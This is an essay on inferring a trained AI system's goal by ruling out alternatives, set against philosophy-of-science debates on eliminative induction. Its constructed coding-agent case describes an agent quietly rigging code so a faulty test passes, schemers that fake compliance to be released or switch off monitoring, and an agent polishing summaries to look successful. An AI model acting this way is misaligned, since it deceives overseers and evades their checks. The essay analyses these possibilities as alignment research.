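# Inferring an AI system's goal by elimination: the premise that the true goal is on the list

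## What it takes to infer a system's goal by ruling out the others

Inferring an AI system's goal by elimination means listing the goals the system might have, testing each against its behaviour and accepting the one that remains. Investigators need a method like this because nobody writes a goal directly into a modern AI system. Developers build a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, and then train it. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the system attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they have to work out afterwards what the resulting behaviour is aimed at.

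A *goal hypothesis* is a claim about what a trained system's behaviour is aimed at, specific enough to predict what the system does in new situations. Saying that a system "wants" something is shorthand for such a claim, and "goal" need not imply an inner life. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes the goals that best describe how a system behaves from the goals that its internal workings explicitly represent. It compares the first to the profit that most of a company's decisions follow, and the second to the company's charitable mission statement. A goal hypothesis is about the first kind of goal.

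Each candidate goal has to predict behaviour in new situations because behaviour in training usually fits several goals at once. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny network to find a piece of cheese in small virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top-right area. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went straight past it towards the top-right corner. It had learned something like "go to the top-right corner, and once there, get the cheese". In the training mazes, that goal earns the same reward as "get the cheese". Kokotajlo adds a third, odder goal that also earns the same reward, which is to get the cheese if it is in the top-right corner and otherwise avoid it. More training in the same mazes would never have distinguished the three. Kokotajlo attributes the outcome to *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to settle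 on some of the functions that fit its data rather than others, and he calls predicting it "more an art than a science".

### A coding agent that passes its tests

Here is a constructed case with more at stake than cheese. A company trains a coding agent, an AI system that reads a request for software, writes the program and runs it. Each training task comes with a written specification and a suite of automated tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right output. Passing the tests earns reward, the numerical score that drives the training. By the end the agent passes nearly all of them and shows no sign of cheating. The company's investigators draw up four goal hypotheses:

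- The intended goal: the agent wants to write software that does what its developers mean it to do.
- Reward: the agent wants the score itself, and good software is how it gets the score.
- A long-term goal of its own: the agent wants something unrelated to the task, and complies because compliance gets it released into the world, where it can pursue that goal.
- Learned proxies: the agent follows a bundle of smaller aims that went along with reward in training, such as turning failing tests into passing ones, keeping changes short and sounding sure of itself.

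*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety, describes three families of motive that could rival the intended goal, which it calls fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. The post starts from *selection*, the process by which training strengthens the internal patterns whose behaviour scores well. If one way of behaving scores best, the best-adapted member of each family behaves that way throughout training, so the training record doesn't show which family a system belongs to. The company has good reason to want to know, because the families could behave differently after release. A schemer might disable oversight or try to steer how people train later models, whereas a kludge, tuned to the situations it met in training, is unlikely to competently carry out a kind of plan it never needed there.

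### The argument and its first premise

Let the investigators run three trials, and let each trial work perfectly, which real ones do not. They give the agent a test that contradicts the specification. An agent with the intended goal would follow the specification and report the bad test; this one quietly bends the program until the test passes. They leave the file that stores its reward open to editing, with good evidence in view that nobody will reverse a change. An agent that wanted reward would give itself a top score, and this one leaves the file alone. Then they arrange an unwatched chance to switch off the monitoring of its successor models, which an agent with long-term plans would take. It does nothing. Their reasoning now runs:

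1. The agent's goal is the intended one, or reward, or a long-term goal of its own, or a bundle of learned proxies.
2. It is not the intended one.
3. It is not reward.
4. It is not a long-term goal of its own.
5. Therefore it is a bundle of learned proxies.

Logicians call this form of argument a disjunctive syllogism. It is valid, so if lines 1 to 4 are true, line 5 must be true. Here it is used for *eliminative inference*, which means concluding that one hypothesis is true because the evidence has ruled out every other hypothesis on a list. The one that remains, here the proxy bundle, is the *surviving hypothesis*. Line 1 is the *exhaustiveness premise*, the claim that the true hypothesis is on the list. The three trials support lines 2, 3 and 4 but not line 1, which the investigators wrote down before they ran the trials.

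Suppose the agent really wants its work to look successful to whoever reviews it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* mentions this goal, "apparent-success seeking", as a possible motive for cheating on tests. It fits the results of the trials. A program that satisfies the bad test looks successful because the whole suite passes. No reviewer opens the reward file, so the agent has no use for it. Monitoring later models doesn't affect how this job looks. The investigators were right to rule out the three goals they did, but they are still wrong about the agent because they didn't think of this one.

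The error would show up later, when the agent is given a job with no test suite and a busy manager who reads only the summary. Investigators who had concluded that the agent pursues proxies would expect it to become clumsy without familiar cues. Instead, it would apply its considerable skill to the summary.

Whether the list included the agent's actual goal, looking successful, depends on how broadly "proxies" is defined. If it means any goal that went along with reward in training, it covers looking successful, but it also covers a great many goals that nobody has named, so it is barely a hypothesis about the agent's goal and predicts nothing in particular about the manager and the summary. If it means only the bundle that the investigators described, it makes predictions but leaves out the agent's actual goal.

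Elimination can also fail when the true goal is a mixture of goals on the list. Kokotajlo allows for weighted compromises, in which a system balances two goals against each other everywhere, and if-else compromises, in which it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. He and two colleagues guessed at the goals of Agent-3, a fictional future system in their scenario *AI 2027*, and gave chances of 80%, 90% and 80% that if-else compromises would feature prominently. If each item on the company's list means "this goal and no other", then ruling out both reward and the developers' intentions as the sole goal does not rule out an agent that cares about reward on some jobs and about its developers' intentions on others.

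### Ravens, argon and a list of goals

The logic is much older than AI. *Science and Certainty* (Norton 1994), a paper on how evidence can make scientists nearly certain of a theory, generalises a form of argument from the logician W. E. Johnson called *demonstrative induction*. This is a deductively valid argument from particular evidence and a more general background premise to a conclusion of intermediate generality. Norton keeps the old name only to avoid coining another, since philosophers now mostly use "induction" for *ampliative inference*, in which the conclusion goes beyond what the premises guarantee.

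Norton uses the standard example of an observer who sees some ravens, all black, and concludes that all ravens are black. The conclusion doesn't follow, since the next raven could be white. If we add the premise that the biology of ravens gives them all the same colour, the conclusion does follow, even from a single black raven. Norton then turns the argument into an eliminative one by reading the added premise as a list of the possibilities it allows: all ravens have colour 1, or all have colour 2, and so on for every colour.

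| | Demonstrative induction | Eliminative induction |
|---|---|---|
| What the argument assumes | Premises of greater generality: all ravens must share one colour | Premises that define a universe of possibilities: all ravens are black, or all are white, or all are red, and so on |
| What the observer adds | Premises of lesser generality: these ravens are black | Premises that eliminate members of that universe: these ravens are black, so the other colours are out |
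| What follows | A conclusion of intermediate generality: all ravens are black | The member not eliminated: all ravens are black |

A list can also be converted back into a general statement of what its members have in common. Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, calls the two forms equivalent and different only in emphasis. He values both because they move the chance of error into a stated premise, where people can examine it.

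The error can be in the premise. Johnson's best example from real science was the argument that every specimen of argon has the same atomic weight, and this specimen has atomic weight 39.9, so every specimen does. Scientists then discovered isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different weights. Natural argon has a steady mix of them, so ordinary samples still agree, but a sample of artificially separated isotopes may not. The measurement and the deduction were sound, but the premise that all specimens have the same atomic weight was false.

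For the coding agent, the general premise behind the list might be "training leaves an agent with a goal whose pursuit would have scored best in training". The company's four items are supposed to be the goals that fit this premise. Norton's list of raven colours is complete because he stipulates that it is, but nobody has a catalogue of the goals that would have scored best in training. Apparent success, for example, fits the premise but is missing from the list. The premise may also be false. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that its account leaves out reflection and deliberation, which it says might be the dominant cause of an AI's motives, and a goal that an agent reached by thinking things over need not be one that training favoured. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also describes the families of goals as "central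 but non-exhaustive".

Even specialists in this form of argument have left possibilities off their lists. Broad (1930), in *The Principles of Demonstrative Induction (II.)*, examined the general postulates that Johnson used as major premises. Johnson assumed that if an effect depends on several factors, and two values of one factor give different effects while the others are held fixed, then every value of that factor gives a different effect. Broad was "quite certain" that this is untrue. In a law of the form E = C₁ sin C₂ with C₁ fixed, values of C₂ that are 2π apart give the same effect, although values between them give others. Such laws govern alternating currents. Johnson had overlooked periodic functions, and his postulate implicitly excluded all of them.

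A premise can also be bad because it has too little support. Norton's example is steady-state cosmology, which Bondi, Gold and Hoyle put forward in 1948. They assumed that the universe looks the same from every place and at every time, added the observation that galaxies recede, and concluded that new matter must be continually created to fill the gaps. Astronomers later refuted the theory, most notably through the cosmic background radiation. On Norton's account, the argument was weak from the start because Bondi, Gold and Hoyle had far too little support for so powerful a principle. The refutation didn't make it weak, since a strong inductive argument can also have a false conclusion.

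### Adding "none of these"

Investigators can make the exhaustiveness premise in line 1 true by logic alone by adding "or none of these" to the end of their list. George Barnard and Leonard Savage debated this move in a 1962 discussion that the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. Barnard had objected that nobody can enumerate every hypothesis that might explain the data. Savage answered that one can always complete the list by "tacking on a catch-all 'something else'". Barnard replied that "we do not know" the probability that a penny comes up heads given the hypothesis "something else".

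A *catch-all* is the hypothesis "none of the listed ones". It makes any list complete but predicts nothing definite, which is the defect Barnard's question points to. The investigators could rule out reward because an agent that wanted reward would have edited the file. But there is no act, in that trial or any other, that an agent would have to perform just because its goal is off the list. So no trial can rule out the catch-all directly, and while it is on the list, the investigators can conclude only "learned proxies, or none of these". They can take a goal out of the catch-all by naming it (apparent success, for example) and then test it, but this doesn't rule out the goals that are still unnamed.

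The last category in Kokotajlo's forecast, "Other goals", is such an item. It covers a few named possibilities, such as an AI picking up its goals from science-fiction stories in its training text, and then anything else that might happen, which he labels "the catchall hypothesis". The three forecasters gave it 50%, 90% and 50%. These figures are the chances that such goals feature prominently, so other categories can also have high figures. They do not measure how likely it is that the whole list misses the true goal, but they do suggest that people who have spent a long time on such a list take its last item seriously. One of the three, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any single answer will be unlikely.

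Savage pointed out that people can ask a question without noticing that they have assumed a complete list of possible answers. Someone who asks "What is the melting point of californium?" assumes that some temperature is the right answer, but californium might pass straight from solid to vapour, or soften gradually as glass does. "What is the agent's goal?" may rest on the same kind of assumption. Kokotajlo thinks an AI system might have steady goals only in circumstances like those of its training, and act unpredictably, though still skilfully, outside them. Every goal on the company's list would be wrong for such a system, just as every temperature would be wrong for californium if it had no melting point.

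Savage accepted a catch-all hypothesis as long as one could believe "in good faith" that it was rather improbable. For a trained network, the grounds for that belief would have to come from facts about how the network is built, how its developers trained it or how learning works in general. What could such facts rule out? And if they leave the exhaustiveness premise only probable, how confident can the investigators remain in the goal that survived their tests?

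## The case for putting the risk in a stated premise

Philosophers who defend eliminative arguments accept that the premise behind the list can be false. They claim that a false premise is easier to find when it is written down than when it is left implicit in a habit of reasoning, and that in the best cases, which come from physics, the premise is so modest that hardly anyone would doubt it.

### Deducing a law from something it explains

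Physicists usually support a theory by deriving observed facts from it. Dorling (1973), in *Demonstrative Induction*, collected arguments that go from a fact to the theory that explains it. One is Coulomb's 1785 argument for the law of electric force. Coulomb measured the force between one pair of small charged balls at three distances and concluded that it falls off with the square of the distance. His law, however, covers every pair of charged bodies. According to Dorling's reconstruction, Coulomb could generalize from one pair because he already believed that a single law gives the force between any two charges from their quantities and their distance apart, so finding the law for one pair gave him the law for all of them.

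Dorling gives the general form of the argument, which in words is:

1. The observed case follows a law of a certain form, with the value *k*.
2. There is some value *n* such that every case follows the law with the value *n*.
3. No case follows the law with two different values.
4. Therefore every case follows the law with the value *k*.

The proof is that all cases share a value (line 2) and the observed case has no value except *k* (line 3), so the shared value is *k*.

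Dorling requires that the added premises not imply the conclusion without the observation, and that a scientist could be more confident in them beforehand than in the law itself. He thinks Coulomb's assumption meets the second requirement and Henry Cavendish's does not. In 1773 Cavendish deduced the same law from a single experiment with two concentric globes, which put the exponent within 0.02 of 2. But he had to assume that the force varies as some inverse power of the distance, and Dorling doubts that anyone then could reasonably have been much surer of that than of the inverse square law.

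For the coding agent, line 2 becomes "there is one goal that the agent pursues in every situation", and line 3 becomes "there is no situation in which the agent's behaviour fits two goals". In physics, line 3 is often trivially true, since nobody thought that Coulomb's balls obeyed two distance laws at once. For a trained system, it is usually false of the behaviour recorded in training. The maze-running network's route, for example, fitted both "get the cheese" and "go to the corner". So the deduction has to start from trials in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. Line 2 is false if the agent's goal changes with its circumstances, as Kokotajlo thinks it might.

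Dorling writes that the method "merely shifts the burden" onto the general premises, so he doesn't offer it as a solution to the general problem of justifying induction. But he thinks a hypothesis gains a good deal when it follows from the facts and some plausible principles, and that we then learn more if it later fails. In 1827 Ampère deduced a formula for the force between two short pieces of current-carrying wire from four experiments and several explicit assumptions, including that the force acts along the line joining the pieces. An experiment against the formula would therefore have cast doubt on some of the most basic assumptions of classical physics, whereas if he had guessed the formula, the same experiment would have discredited only one arbitrary-looking guess.

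### Risk in a rule and risk in an assumption

Norton objects that the usual accounts of evidence don't deal with rival theories. If a theory gains support by entailing the observations, then an altered version that entails the same observations gains just as much. Requiring a good explanation doesn't solve this problem. A physicist in 1905 had good reason to accept H. A. Lorentz's electrodynamics, which explained why experiments failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But physicists came to judge that Einstein's special relativity, published that year, explained it better. An eliminative argument deals with rivals directly, because its conclusion is that the evidence excludes every other theory within a stated range.

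Any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence carries some chance of error, which Norton calls *inductive risk*. He distinguishes risk in a rule of inference from risk in an assumption. In the raven example, the rule "what holds of the instances holds of the whole kind" needs a general defence of its reliability, a task Norton considers extremely problematic. Biologists can investigate the assumption that raven biology allows only one colour.

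Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, extends the point to all inductive reasoning. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists readily rely on the first, while the second is unreliable. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, although a few elements, such as sulphur, come in forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures. Once we know which fact an inference depends on, we can collect evidence about that fact and correct our view of it.

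The coding agent's investigators could follow the rule "accept whichever goal best fits the behaviour so far", but they would then have to judge how well that rule works for trained systems in general. Alternatively, they could state the premise that this kind of training leaves an agent with one of four goals. Anyone can dispute that premise by describing a fifth goal, as in the example of apparent success.

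Norton says that even when the premise is stated, the assurance an eliminative argument gives is worthless if that premise is very risky. He thinks the best protection is to look for arguments in which the range of possibilities is very large and the general premise correspondingly weak. He admits that nothing guarantees such an argument for any given theory and evidence, but he thinks physics has some exceptionally good ones.

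### How physicists deduced the quantum

In *The determination of theory by evidence*, Norton (1993) develops at length the example of radiation from a hot black body, a body that absorbs all the radiation falling on it. Physicists around 1900 wanted to explain how the energy of this radiation is spread over its frequencies. In 1900 Lummer and Pringsheim circulated measurements at longer wavelengths than before, and these contradicted Max Planck's existing theory. Planck found a new formula that fitted. His derivation relied on the assumption that a resonator (an electric charge vibrating at a frequency ν) can have only the energies 0, hν, 2hν, 3hν and so on, where h is a constant. In classical physics, its energy can take any value in a continuous range.

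The assumption fit the spectrum well, but it contradicted a fundamental part of classical theory. A physicist could still reasonably hope that a gentler change to the theory would give the same spectrum and keep energy continuous. Paul Ehrenfest in 1911 and Henri Poincaré in 1912 showed that no such change was possible, by arguing that the spectrum itself requires energy to be discontinuous.

Their general premise was that black-body radiation is a system of very many components that exchange energy and have reached equilibrium, so we observe the most probable behaviour of the whole system. Boltzmann and Gibbs had developed this way of treating heat. Ehrenfest and Poincaré weakened the premise further by leaving open whether the components' energies are continuous.

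The core of the reasoning takes only a few lines of mathematics. Let *w*(η) be the weight of the energy η for one component, that is, how available that energy is before temperature comes into it. The function *w* is unknown. If it is constant, all energies are equally available, as in classical physics. If it consists of isolated spikes, the component has separate energy levels. At a given temperature, the statistical premise makes the probability of energy η proportional to *w*(η)e^(−αη), where α is inversely proportional to the temperature. Now define

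Φ(α) = ∫ e^(−αη) *w*(η) dη, taken over all energies from zero up.

The component's mean energy is then U = −d(log Φ)/dα.

If *w* is constant, Φ is proportional to 1/α and U equals 1/α. Every component then has the same mean energy at every frequency, and since there is no highest frequency, the total energy is infinite. Rayleigh and Jeans had reached this absurd result from classical physics.

Ehrenfest and Poincaré reasoned in the opposite direction, from the measured energies to the weights. Planck's formula gives U = hν/(e^(αhν) − 1). Integrating this gives, apart from a constant factor,

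Φ = 1/(1 − e^(−αhν)) = 1 + e^(−αhν) + e^(−2αhν) + e^(−3αhν) + …

Each term is the contribution of a single spike in *w*, and the spikes are at 0, hν, 2hν, 3hν, ..., with nothing between them. Poincaré used a theorem of Fourier's to recover *w* from Φ. Since Φ determines *w*, no other weighting gives Planck's spectrum, including weightings that nobody had thought of.

A sceptic could still object that measurements are never exact and that other formulas also fitted the data. Poincaré, and Ehrenfest more thoroughly, therefore started from much weaker evidence, assuming only that the total energy of the radiation is finite. That assumption is enough to force a discontinuity at zero energy. When α is very large, the factor e^(−αη) makes every contribution to Φ negligible except the one at exactly η = 0. If there is no weight there, Φ approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. U is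 the rate of that fall, so it can't decrease quickly. In the classical case, it shrinks only as 1/α. By a thermodynamic scaling law, a component's weights depend only on the ratio of its energy to its frequency, so going to higher frequencies at one temperature has the same effect on U/ν as raising α. The high-frequency components would therefore keep too much energy, and the total would again be infinite. For the total to be finite, a definite share of the weight must be at exactly zero energy, apart from whatever is spread over the energies above it.

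This conclusion is weaker than Planck's hypothesis, since it leaves open what happens above zero. Ehrenfest showed that the closer the assumed formula is to Planck's, the closer the discontinuity it implies is to Planck's.

### Trying to escape the premise

Anyone who wanted to keep energy continuous now had to reject the statistical premise, and physicists knew that this would conflict with the second law of thermodynamics. If radiation is not made of many components, its thermal properties are not averages, and its energy and pressure would show none of the tiny random fluctuations that such averages have. But radiation can exchange energy with a gas, which does fluctuate, and an analysis that Einstein published in 1909 implied that the two together would violate that law.

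James Jeans tried another way out by denying the equilibrium. According to *Appendix II* to Planck's book on heat radiation, he supposed that the observed balance between radiation and matter was only apparent, and that the true balance arrives too slowly to observe. Such an explanation depends on the details of how matter emits radiation. Norton reports that Jeans could not find a classical mechanism that agreed with both the spectrum and the known behaviour of electric charges. It was especially hard to explain why the spectrum is the same whatever the body is made of, which follows easily if there is equilibrium. Jeans gave up and became a leading advocate of the quantum theory.

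Norton's claim is about what the evidence justified, and the history of how physicists were persuaded is more complicated. *Paul Ehrenfest on the Necessity of Quanta (1911)* (2004), a study of Ehrenfest's notebooks and letters, concludes that his contemporaries largely missed the essential points of his paper. Norton himself says other successes mattered a great deal, first with the specific heats of solids at low temperatures and then with atomic spectra.

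*Classical physics and early quantum theory* also challenges the example directly, arguing against Norton and Poincaré that classical mechanics is compatible with the black-body evidence. If that is right, the premises in Norton's best example rule out less than he thought.

### What a good premise looks like

Norton requires the premise to be weak and the range of possibilities to be large. These are the same requirement, because a weaker premise allows more possibilities. The statistical premise allowed every weighting *w*, including the classical one that most physicists expected to be right. The evidence then excluded infinitely many weightings at once, without anyone having to name them. The company's premise about its coding agent is far stronger, since it excludes all but four goals before the first trial begins.

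The company can't easily rely on a premise as weak as the physicists'. Suppose its investigators assumed only that the agent's behaviour depends on its inputs in some way that its network can compute. Hardly anyone would object, but three trials would rule out very few of those possibilities. Ehrenfest and Poincaré could start from a weak premise because Φ determines *w* completely. Nobody has a comparable theorem for deriving an agent's goal from its behaviour in a few trials. Investigators of trained systems therefore need a stronger premise than the physicists did, and more support for it.

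That support has to be independent of the conclusion's appeal and of the elimination's success. The statistical premise was supported by the record of statistical mechanics, and physicists had found specific faults in the obvious ways of denying it. Dorling's demand for greater initial confidence can be checked in practice by asking whether people who dislike the conclusion would grant the premise. Jeans disliked the quantum and could see what followed from granting equilibrium, so he looked for a mechanism that would let him deny it. For the coding agent, the company could show its list to someone who firmly expects the intended goal and to someone who firmly expects a long-term goal, before either has seen the trials.

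Norton concedes that supporting a general premise typically takes ampliative inference. Evidence is generally logically weaker than the theory it supports, so the reasoning has to go beyond the evidence at some point. In Norton's later account, when the premise and evidence together entail the conclusion, scientists took the risk when they accepted the premise and don't need to take it again.

The concession matters most when a science goes through a revolution. Old observations usually survive a revolution, and quantum theory required essentially no correction to the accumulated measurements of planetary motion, electricity, magnetism and light. Norton points out that if eliminative arguments had established the old theory, scientists must reject or modify the general premises of those arguments. In this case, they had to reject the assumption that equations of a certain form, named after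 William Rowan Hamilton, describe all fundamental physical processes. The assumption was very general and had long been successful, and equations of that form had even survived the move to relativity. Yet Poincaré opened his 1912 paper by promising to show that the assumption was inadequate for black-body radiation.

As with steady-state cosmology, Norton does not count the later refutation against the earlier reasoning. He adds that the more often scientists take inductive risks, the more likely it is that some of their conclusions will be refuted, even if they drew all of them properly. This offers limited reassurance to a company about to release an agent, because the company needs its conclusion to be true as well as properly drawn.

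### Does moving the risk make it smaller?

Magnus (2008), in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference*, agrees that scientists have used these arguments, sometimes to good effect, but denies that the arguments justify their conclusions any better than ampliative ones would. He begins with formal logic, where every system of proof needs at least one rule. Lewis Carroll illustrated this with a tortoise who accepts P and "if P then Q" but keeps demanding another premise before he will accept Q. Beyond that minimum, logicians can build a system with many axioms and one rule or one with no axioms and many rules. The two can prove the same things, so the choice between them is practical.

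Scientific inference allows the same exchange. We can make any argument that goes beyond its evidence deductive by adding the premise "if this evidence holds, so does this conclusion". We can also make any deductive argument from an uncertain premise ampliative by replacing that premise with the evidence for it. The coding agent's investigators, for example, could replace their list with a rule of inferring learned proxies when an agent trained in this way fails the trials for the intended goal, for reward and for a long-term goal. The rule would lead from the same trials to the same conclusion, and it would be wrong in the same cases, such as when the agent's goal is to look successful.

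Massimi (2004), in *What Demonstrative Induction Can Do Against the Threat of Underdetermination*, sees an advantage in how the method confines the risk to certain premises instead of spreading it through the whole inference. Magnus compares this to the advice to lift with your legs and not your back. He says the advice may be sound, but "the weight is the same in either case".

This seems logically right, and it is compatible with much of what Norton says, since he speaks of relocating risk and concedes that some always remains. Their disagreement is about whether people judge premises better than they judge rules. Norton thinks they do. Magnus answers that this is a psychological claim, that it would have to hold for most scientists and through changes of method, and that he knows of no evidence for it.

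Magnus also separates two questions that he thinks Norton conflates: whether good induction depends on facts about the particular subject, and whether those facts should appear as premises or be built into rules. Bismuth and wax show that the facts matter, but a rule restricted to chemical elements would work as well as a premise about them. Similarly, the rule about the coding agent is as easy to challenge as the list because it is stated in the same detail. So the benefit Norton describes seems to come from being specific and explicit, and stating a premise is a convenient way to be both.

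Another worry is where the justification ends. If a premise needs ampliative support, and that support depends on another fact, then that fact needs support too. Norton replies that this regress is ordinary science, in which scientists support facts with other facts, and those with others. He contrasts it with the regress facing anyone who defends a universal rule of induction. They must argue from the rule's past successes, then defend the rule used in that argument, and so on through ever grander inductions that nobody carries out. Norton leaves open how the chains of facts end. They might end harmlessly in plain experience, but he claims only that nobody has shown the regress to be harmful. Magnus finds this no more secure than stopping at inferences we find unproblematic.

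Even if Norton is right about science as a whole, a particular chain can be short and weak. Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, notes that Norton sometimes calls what licenses an induction "facts" and sometimes "postulates". The difference matters here because a postulate can be false. The company's premise is a postulate until someone has shown that training leaves agents like this one with one of four goals.

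### Accepted frameworks and free parameters

John Worrall accepts that evidence can support a theory conclusively through a deduction of this kind, but only for people who have already accepted a general framework. He calls the support "ineliminably conditional", in a passage Magnus quotes. He thinks ampliative reasoning has to establish the framework before deduction can fill in the details. Magnus objects that Worrall gives no rule for when to accept a framework, and that the boundaries between frameworks are often arbitrary. These are gaps in Worrall's account of when to use each kind of reasoning, but the support is still conditional, as Norton's concession about ampliative inference already implies.

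Bonk (1997), in *Newtonian gravity, quantum discontinuity and the determination of theory by evidence*, goes further and argues that these deductions do not support their conclusions by eliminating rivals. He examines Joseph Bertrand's deduction of the inverse square law of gravitation and Ralph Fowler's deduction of quantised energy from Planck's formula. Magnus explains that the general premises in such cases amount to a theory with some numbers left unspecified, which the data then determine.

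Isaac Newton's treatment of planetary orbits, an example that Norton himself uses, illustrates Bonk's point. Suppose that the sun's pull varies as 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance from the sun. In a nearly circular orbit, a planet then turns through 180°/√(3−n) between its farthest point from the sun and its nearest. If n is 2, the angle is 180° and the long axis of the orbit stays fixed. If n were 2.1, the angle would be about 190° and the axis would rotate by about 19° on every orbit. Observed orbits keep their axes fixed, so n is 2. This is an excellent way to measure n, but it gives hardly any reason to believe that the sun attracts the planets by a power law, because every possibility it considers is a power law.

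Bonk's objection has less force against the argument from finite total energy. *Reasoning from Phenomena* (1991), an essay on Newton's method, says that the general constraints in such arguments can leave open the form of whole functions as well as the values of numbers. Ehrenfest and Poincaré left open the whole function *w*, including the continuous weighting their opponents believed in. An elimination supports its conclusion against the rivals that its premise allows. The company's list includes the intended goal, reward and a long-term goal, so perfect trials could support proxies over each of those, but they give no support for proxies over a goal that the list leaves out.

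Despite these objections, Norton's advice is still useful as a discipline of stating the premise, making it as weak as the evidence allows, and looking for support that doesn't depend on the conclusion. But people can examine only the assumptions they know they are making. Ampère stated his crucial assumptions, and physicists now reject his formula. According to Dorling, we can understand where the deduction went wrong only by considering the relativity of simultaneity, which means that observers in relative motion can disagree about which events happen at the same time. Until 1905 this was an unconceived alternative, a serious possibility that nobody had yet thought of.

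## The objection that the true hypothesis may not be on the list

Ampère couldn't have listed the relativity of simultaneity among his options, because nobody had thought of it yet. Sceptics about eliminative inference believe that scientists are usually in the same position when they study things they can't observe directly. The worry goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who warned against accepting a hypothesis as probably true because it accounts for everything known. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes do this, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

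### Duhem's dilemma

The French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem raised the same worry about crucial experiments, in which two theories predict different results and the outcome is supposed to refute one and so establish the other. His example was a long dispute over whether light consists of fast particles or is a wave, a vibration travelling through a medium. The particle theory predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it would travel more slowly. Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds, and physicists took his result to show that light is slower in water.

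One of Duhem's two objections was that the particle theory made its prediction only with further assumptions about how a medium acts on the particles, so a physicist could have kept the particles and changed one of those assumptions. The coding agent's investigators face the same problem in lines 2 to 4 of their argument. An agent that wants reward might leave the reward file alone because it never noticed that it could edit the file, though better trials make that less likely.

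The other objection would stand even if the experiment were perfect. If two theorems in geometry contradict each other, one has to be true. Duhem asked whether two hypotheses in physics ever form such a "strict dilemma". Light might be particles or waves, but it might also be something else, and physicists did later adopt a quantum account that matches neither of the theories Foucault compared. Improving Foucault's apparatus could not have shown them that a hypothesis was missing, and running better trials can't complete the company's list either.

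### The best of a bad lot

In 1989, Bas van Fraassen raised a matching objection to inference to the best explanation, in which people accept the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its available competitors. The available hypotheses may all be false, in which case even someone who always picks the best one will reach a false conclusion. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* sets out this problem and the main attempts to dismiss it.

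Peter Lipton, a leading defender of this kind of inference, answered that people can always compare a hypothesis with its negation. One of the two must be true, so the better one can't be the best of a bad lot. Dellsén tests this on an example from Jonathan Weisberg. You come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains all of this, while "nobody broke in" explains none of it, because it rejects one explanation without offering another. The comparison therefore favours a burglary, but it would equally favour "your brother staged a burglary" over its negation.

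The same thing happens with the agent. "It does not pursue learned proxies" makes no specific prediction about what the agent will do when a test contradicts the specification, so the comparison would favor the hypothesis that it does pursue them. The hypothesis that the agent pursues apparent success would be favored over its own negation just as easily.

Jonah Schupbach replied differently, by defending the form of the inference. He argued that a good form of inference preserves the quality of its inputs, and that poor inputs are not a flaw in the form. Dellsén rejects this reply too, but even someone who accepts it needs good inputs, which for the company means independent support for its list.

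Another of Lipton's arguments is harder to dismiss. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, reports Lipton's claim that scientists can rank theories reliably only if the background theories they use are approximately true. So a sceptic who grants that scientists rank theories well has also granted that they know a good deal. This argument may have some force in a mature science, but the company's investigators rank their four goals by simple predictions about three situations, which takes hardly any theory of how training produces goals. They could rank the goals well and still have little idea which goals training can produce.

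### How three biologists missed the gene

Many philosophers think the bare possibility of an unknown rival shouldn't reduce anyone's confidence in a theory. Philip Kitcher demanded, "Give us a rival explanation", and said we could then consider whether it is serious. Kyle Stanford agrees that a bare possibility isn't enough, but in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he offers historical evidence that serious rivals usually exist even when nobody can name one.

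Stanford holds that elimination is reliable only when people can be reasonably sure they considered all the likely or plausible alternatives before ruling any out. He accepts that they often can. Magnus gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth did it, and there may be no other possibility worth taking seriously. Stanford objects to elimination in matters far from ordinary experience, such as the constitution of matter, the remote past and the finest workings of living bodies. There, he argues, scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few well-supported theories, and later scientists have found radically different ones that the earlier evidence supported just as well. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) reproduces his list of examples. In medicine, for instance, doctors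 attributed disease first to imbalanced humours, then to bad air, then to contagion and finally to germs.

Stanford examined heredity most closely, and *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford, 2006) deals with its best-known episode, Charles Darwin's theory of pangenesis. The theory held that every part of the body gives off minute particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. Hodge (2010) counts pangenesis and natural selection as Darwin's only two completely general theories.

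In Darwin's theory of heredity, a father's hands help to make his daughter's hands. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, summarises Stanford's argument that Darwin never considered that a common cause, a hereditary material, might have separately shaped the father's hands and then the daughter's. Winther (2000), in *Darwin on Variation and Heredity*, finds that Darwin thought of heredity as a process of development rather than transmission, which may be why he did not think of this alternative.

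Francis Galton and August Weismann worked on heredity within the same quarter century, and each missed different possibilities. Galton assumed that units of hereditary information express themselves automatically. He didn't consider that the effect of one unit might depend on its relations to others, or that hereditary material might encode an organ without itself growing into it. Weismann never thought of a way for cells to become as different as skin and liver while each kept a full copy of the organism's hereditary information. Biologists now accept all three of the possibilities they missed.

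Stanford chose biology because he expected the problem to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also chose a period recent enough that its biologists shared basic assumptions with their successors, such as the rejection of a special life force.

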